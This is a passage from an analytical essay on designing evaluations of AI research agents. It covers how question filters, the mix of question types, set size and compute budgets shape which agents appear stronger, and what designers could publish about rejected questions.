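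Open questions avoid some of these errors because they have no stored answer that could be wrong. This matters because *HLE-Verified* (2026) found more faults in the answers and explanations of problematic items in Humanity's Last Exam than in the questions. But the success conditions of an open question can fail in the same way as OpenAI's tests, by accepting only the method that the contributor had in mind or requiring a result that the question never asks for.

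Adding more filtering agents does not help here. Phang and colleagues found that, whichever model they used, the questions left after filtering were disproportionately ones whose answers human annotators disagreed on. They expected a combination of models to have the same problem.

Comparing a strong model with a weak one catches some faulty questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that kept training questions on which the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's. According to the report, when the weak model does better, the reference answer is often plausible but incorrect. However, the filter also kept every question the weak model never solved, so impossible questions could pass. The filter also favours whichever model the designer assumed to be stronger, so neither of the two models should be in the final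 comparison.

A subject expert has to check the questions that remain after the easy ones are removed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. A check against the original exams found two wrong answer keys, while the other questions with very low scores were difficult, relied on images or referred to other questions. Stump and colleagues sent questions still unsolved after the third round back to the people who wrote them.

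For an open question, the specialist should also see the agents' attempts, because a flaw in the question is easier to notice once several agents have failed in the same way. The designer should rewrite or drop the question if the specialist can't think of an experiment within the budget that would meet every success condition regardless of its result. If the specialist can think of one, and the agents ran poor experiments or misread good ones, the question is probably hard enough to keep.

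## How the choice of questions shapes what is measured

Questions that pass all these checks are not a random sample of machine learning research, so agents may do better or worse on them than on the research they are meant to represent. This selection effect can arise even if every question in the set is good.

### What each screen removes

| Screen | Work it removes | Ability that goes untested |
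|---|---|---|
| Cost | Large training runs | Keeping a run going on hundreds of processors, and knowing when to stop it |
| Precise wording | Vague problems | Noticing that something needs explaining, and turning it into a question |
| Gradability | Results that take months to prove their worth, or that experts dispute | Judging what will matter later |
| Difficulty | Routine work | Doing ordinary tasks quickly and reliably |

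The evaluation budget has the most obvious effect on what is measured. Moukpe and colleagues acknowledge that their 12-hour limit excludes training across several machines and experiments that need weeks of compute. Some problems arise only in such runs. For example, training may become unstable after ten days, and somebody has to decide whether to restart it from an earlier checkpoint.

When an evaluation sets a precise research question, agents don't choose between an empirical study and a new method, so the results can't show how they differ in making that choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, let three agents choose their own questions within 13 computer science topics, such as interpretability and compiler optimization. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 117. Codex, using GPT-5.4, produced an empirical study 87%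 of the time, while Kimi Code, using Kimi K2.5, proposed a new method 79% of the time. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, did each 46% of the time.

When every question must have an answer that graders can judge, the evaluation favours the less contested parts of the field. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If an evaluation's graders almost never disagree, its questions probably leave out much of the research that experts disagree about.

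Companies' own figures can have the same problem. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's success charts from September 2026 exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, fail at 40, and the other 20 outcomes are uncertain, a chart that excludes those 20 shows a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Filtering tasks by difficulty changes what a score means. In *FrontierCS 2*, 16 of the 48 tasks were passed by none of the 12 agents, and the median task is about as hard as the strongest agent can handle. If a designer adjusts a set until agents solve 20% of it, that score does not mean that agents can do a fifth of research, because the routine tasks that the filter removed may take up much of a researcher's week.

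Questions that fit an evaluation budget typically call for a small experiment on a problem somebody else has stated, with a result that graders can assess in a few days. An agent still has to choose what to compare, rule out other explanations, notice when an approach has failed and decide when the evidence is strong enough. These abilities are worth testing. In the shadow evaluations, both agents completed all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious research targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

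### Success on different kinds of work

The choice of questions matters partly because agents are better at some kinds of research work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where agents speed up the company's own research and where they remain unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

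These agents would score about 74% on an evaluation with nine monitoring tasks for every inference task, and about 30% if the proportions were reversed.

Leaving out large-scale work to fit a small budget removes both the inference systems that agents find hard and the long training runs that they monitor well, so it does not necessarily make agents look better than they are.

OpenAI's figures involve selection too, because researchers decided which tasks to give to agents and presumably kept for themselves some that they expected agents to fail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Agents rarely did any high-level planning between January and August 2026, so their success rates on the work they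 were given are weak evidence of how well they would plan.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR also report that models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research but remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America. Models fell short of human performance when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, where METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar is presumably lower than real usefulness, since METR's staff still considered none of the designs useful.

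The tasks in this comparison differ in subject, judging philosophical arguments versus programming, as well as in whether a program can check the answer. The length of the work may also matter. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), summarising earlier benchmarks, concludes that agents can match or beat human experts on short, well-scoped tasks but fall short over longer periods. Open questions tend to take a long time and be loosely defined, so it is hard to tell which causes more trouble.

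FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, stays within machine learning but does not tell agents how to measure their progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 challenges in which agents get 12 hours and access to H100s, and must develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics. All five models tested fell below the target. Either the lack of a given metric or a demanding target could explain this result. Giving the agents a suitable metric in half of the attempts at each challenge would separate the two explanations. If their results hardly improved with the metric, its absence would not be the main obstacle.

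### When the mix decides the ranking

The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Even that ranking is reliable only if the benchmark combines different abilities in roughly the right proportions.

Suppose an evaluation has two types of question. On fast-feedback questions, an agent can try a change and see within minutes whether it helped. On experimental-design questions, the agent first has to work out which experiment would answer the question. Agent A scores 0.8 on the first type and 0.2 on the second, and agent B scores 0.6 and 0.5.

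| Share of fast-feedback questions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The agents are the same in every row, but A leads when fast-feedback questions make up more than 60% of the set, and B leads when they make up less.

A designer can end up with a lopsided mix without intending to. In this invented example, the candidate pool contains 50 questions of each type:

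| Reason for rejection | Fast-feedback | Experimental-design |
|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | 8 | 9 |
| Nobody could word it precisely | 1 | 11 |
| No agreed way to judge an answer | 1 | 13 |
| Already answered | 10 | 7 |
| Too easy | 10 | 5 |
| **Accepted** | **20** | **5** |

B would lead by 0.55 to 0.50 on the whole pool, but A leads by 0.68 to 0.58 on the 25 accepted questions. Most of the imbalance comes from wording and judging, which removed 24 experimental-design questions and only two of the others. The example keeps each agent's scores fixed to show the effect of the mix alone. In practice, the accepted questions of each type would also differ from the rejected ones, and removing easy questions would lower every agent's scores.

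A real evaluation came close to such a reversal. In ResearchArena, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the three agents review all 117 papers, with access to the code and logs, and score them from 0 to 10. Claude Code averaged 4.60 over all 13 topics and Codex averaged 4.51. Claude Code's lead came from the five topics that needed no GPU, and both agents averaged about 4.5 on the other eight. One of those eight was supervised representation learning, where Codex scored 4.89 and Claude Code about 3.78. Two more topics with scores like these would have put Codex ahead overall.

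The grading method also changed which topics seemed to suit an agent. An automatic reviewer that saw only the finished papers rated Codex's GPU work 0.61 points higher than its other work, while reviewers who could inspect the code rated it slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that good-looking papers are easier to write on GPU topics, because the fields are well established, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

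### Two, 15 or 25 questions

Even with the right mix of question types, a small set may rank the wrong agent first by chance. Suppose a designer draws questions at random from a large pool in which 80% are the fast-feedback type, so A's true lead is 0.10. Each agent attempts each question once and either passes or fails, with the success rates above.

| Number of questions | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
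|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the shadow evaluations | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| 15, as in *Into the Unknown* | 65% | 13% | 22% |
| 25, as in FrontierML | 73% | 9% | 18% |

With 25 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the agents is about ±0.26, much larger than the difference. Detecting a lead of 0.10 reliably would take about 350 questions. Partial credit would reduce the noise somewhat.

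Results for a single type of question are even less certain. If five of the 25 questions concern experimental design, A will do at least as well as B on those five about one time in four, even though B's success rate is two and a half times as high. A designer who wants to compare agents on experimental design therefore has to collect more questions of that type, even if this makes the set less representative. The designer can correct for the extra questions by weighting the two types separately in the overall score.

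Difficulty filters make the problem worse because hard questions are scarce. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's test had few very long tasks and the model had already solved most of the test. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed how long a person would need instead of measuring it.

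Testing an agent on two questions can show a good deal about how it works, especially if experts read its logs, but two questions are too few to rank similar agents or estimate how often agents succeed.

### Whether small budgets hide ability

Zhang and colleagues tested a common objection to questions that need little compute, which is that agents could do much better with more. They reran the eight GPU topics with Codex on H100s, which are much faster than the A6000 used in the main experiment. They kept the rest of the budget the same and again asked for three papers per topic. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that Codex was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by compute.

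The result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Each average comes from 24 papers. If the review scores varied as much as the automatic reviewer's scores for Codex (standard deviation 0.85), the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.2. The paper also reports one H100 in its setup description but eight in its results, so it is unclear how much extra compute the agent had.

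Codex may also have been the agent least likely to benefit. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as underpowered if its experiments were too limited, for example because they used a single small dataset or one seed where the question called for several. Here is how often this happened:

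| Agent | Topics without a GPU | GPU topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13% | 33% |
| Codex | 40% | 42% |
| Kimi Code | 67% | 92% |

Codex ran underpowered experiments at almost the same rate whether or not the topic needed a GPU, whereas the other two agents ran them more often on GPU topics. Limited compute could explain this, but so could the broader experiments that GPU topics require. Kimi Code spent only about four hours per paper, so it was probably not short of compute. Claude Code spent 13 hours and would have been a better agent for the rerun.

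The main shadow evaluations also provide evidence against the objection. Both agents left more than half of their model-usage allowance unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the rest. An agent that stops early because it thinks it has finished will not do better with a larger budget.

Compute matters more on fast-feedback tasks, where an agent improves by trying many candidates. *AIRA_2* (2026) estimates that on compute-heavy tasks in MLE-Bench, an agent that waits for each result before continuing can test only about one to 20 candidates a day. At one a day, it has almost no chance to learn from its results. More testing can also be harmful, because an agent that repeatedly selects whichever candidate scores best on the same validation data will eventually favour solutions that fit those data by chance.

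A short time limit can also change how agents rank, because an agent that starts behind may overtake another by making better use of feedback. If one agent is ahead after two hours and the other after 20, a two-hour evaluation would lead someone to choose the wrong agent for longer projects. Bespoke Labs designed its 29-task benchmark AutoResearchExam around this possibility. Each attempt runs for 24 hours, and the benchmark measures how quickly the agent's score on hidden test data improves.

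These results suggest that, with the agents tested so far, a small budget hides more ability on fast-feedback tasks than on open questions. That could change with agents that design better experiments, because they will have more good ideas than they have compute to test. Designers should therefore repeat the comparison with each new generation of agents instead of relying on Codex's result from early 2026.

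Open questions have no running score to plot, but designers can save the agent's work at intervals and have experts grade an early version as well as the final one. Grading is expensive, so they might do this for only a few attempts.

### From small questions to research at AI companies

Many people want these evaluations to show whether agents can speed up research at AI companies. One view is that small questions leave out most of what matters there, because the companies' most important decisions concern models that cost millions of dollars to train. Findings from small models do not always hold for large ones, and some of the work, such as finding which of several thousand processors is corrupting a training run, arises only at large scale.

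There is some evidence that agents do worse inside companies than benchmarks suggest. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models perform less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that benchmark results imply a length 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

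Naam estimated the benchmark lengths by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. People also disagree about what such a gap means. Employees' tasks may depend on unwritten knowledge about the company's code, which a new human employee would lack too. Employees may also apply a higher standard than a test program does. Neither explanation has much to do with experiment size. A small open question in an unfamiliar, poorly documented codebase might therefore predict an agent's usefulness to a company better than a large training run with clear instructions.

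On the other view, small experiments make up much of real research, even at companies with huge computing resources. Researchers try ideas on small models first because testing every idea at full size would take too much compute. Developers predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, one such run would take about 370 H100-hours, which is more than most evaluations allow for an attempt but well within the 3,000 GPU-hours of InnovationEval. An agent that can design and interpret experiments of this size could contribute to the research behind a large model without training one.

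Part of the skill of machine learning research at a company is knowing which small-scale results will hold at full scale. An evaluation with only small questions can test whether an agent's conclusion is true for small models, and perhaps whether the agent is suitably cautious about larger ones. It can't test whether the agent would have chosen the right design for the large run, unless the designer reuses the result of one large experiment across all attempts.

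Agents that fail at open questions can still speed up research. Suppose agents do 60% of a company's research work five times as fast and do nothing for the other 40%, which includes choosing questions and judging results. The work then takes 52% as long as before, so research runs almost twice as fast. The speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times while people do that 40% at their old pace. Open questions are therefore more useful for studying what limits the speedup than for estimating its current size, which depends more on the routine work that difficulty filters remove. For example, OpenAI's agents have taken over some troubleshooting that the company's support teams used to do.

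Even direct access to a company may not settle how much AI speeds up its research. METR studied research at Anthropic from the inside and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, Newsroom America reports. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A set of 15 or 25 questions cannot resolve that uncertainty, but it can test a narrower claim, for example that an agent can answer a researcher's question well enough for the researcher to rely on the answer.

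### What designers can publish

Readers can judge a selection effect only if they know what the designer left out. Epoch AI notes that the mathematician Terence Tao has criticised announcements of AI solutions to open problems for omitting the failures. Developers who submit AI-written papers to conferences can also report the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. A benchmark designer could likewise try agents on 60 questions and publish only the 15 with the most striking results, while reporting every score accurately.

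FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by reporting results for every conjecture in its fixed set. Readers know that Bloom picked difficult problems, so they should not expect a model that scores 3% to solve 3% of all the open problems on his website.

For machine learning questions, the most useful record is a table of rejections like the invented one above, with a reason for every question and separate counts for each type. "We kept 25 of 100 candidates" would be accurate for that pool, but it would leave out that 20 of those kept were fast-feedback questions and only five were experimental-design questions. If a question failed several checks, the designer can list the first one it failed and state the order of the checks, since a different order would change the counts.

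Designers should decide on the types before they see any results. Otherwise they could draw the boundaries so that a favoured agent does well in most categories. Two people can sort the questions independently, and designers can report how often the two disagreed. OpenAI's six phases could also serve as categories, although one open question usually involves several of them. In that case, grading parts of each attempt separately, such as the experimental design, the code and the interpretation, makes more sense.

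Reporting results by type lets readers apply their own weights. If A and B have the scores in the ranking example, a reader who thinks only 30% of real research offers fast feedback can calculate that B leads by 0.53 to 0.38. The designer should report the number of questions next to each average, because "one of five" shows the uncertainty better than "20%". However, reweighting cannot restore a type of research that the screens removed completely, and the few experimental-design questions that remain may be unusually clear-cut.

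A more direct check is to run agents on some of the rejected questions. The designer could randomly choose five that nobody could word precisely or judge by agreed criteria, write each one as well as possible, and have two experts grade every attempt independently. At the illustrative price of $2,200 per attempt, testing two agents once on each question would cost $22,000. The grades would be less reliable than those in the main evaluation, and five questions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, if the agent that leads the main evaluation does clearly worse than the other agent on most of these questions, readers have reason to doubt that its lead extends to vaguer research.

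A designer can often publish the rejected questions even while the accepted ones have to stay private. Questions that needed too much compute may suit a team with more processors, and listing questions that already have answers can save others a literature search. The designer should hold back near-duplicates of accepted questions and anything a contributor gave in confidence, but can still immediately publish how many of these there were and why they were rejected.
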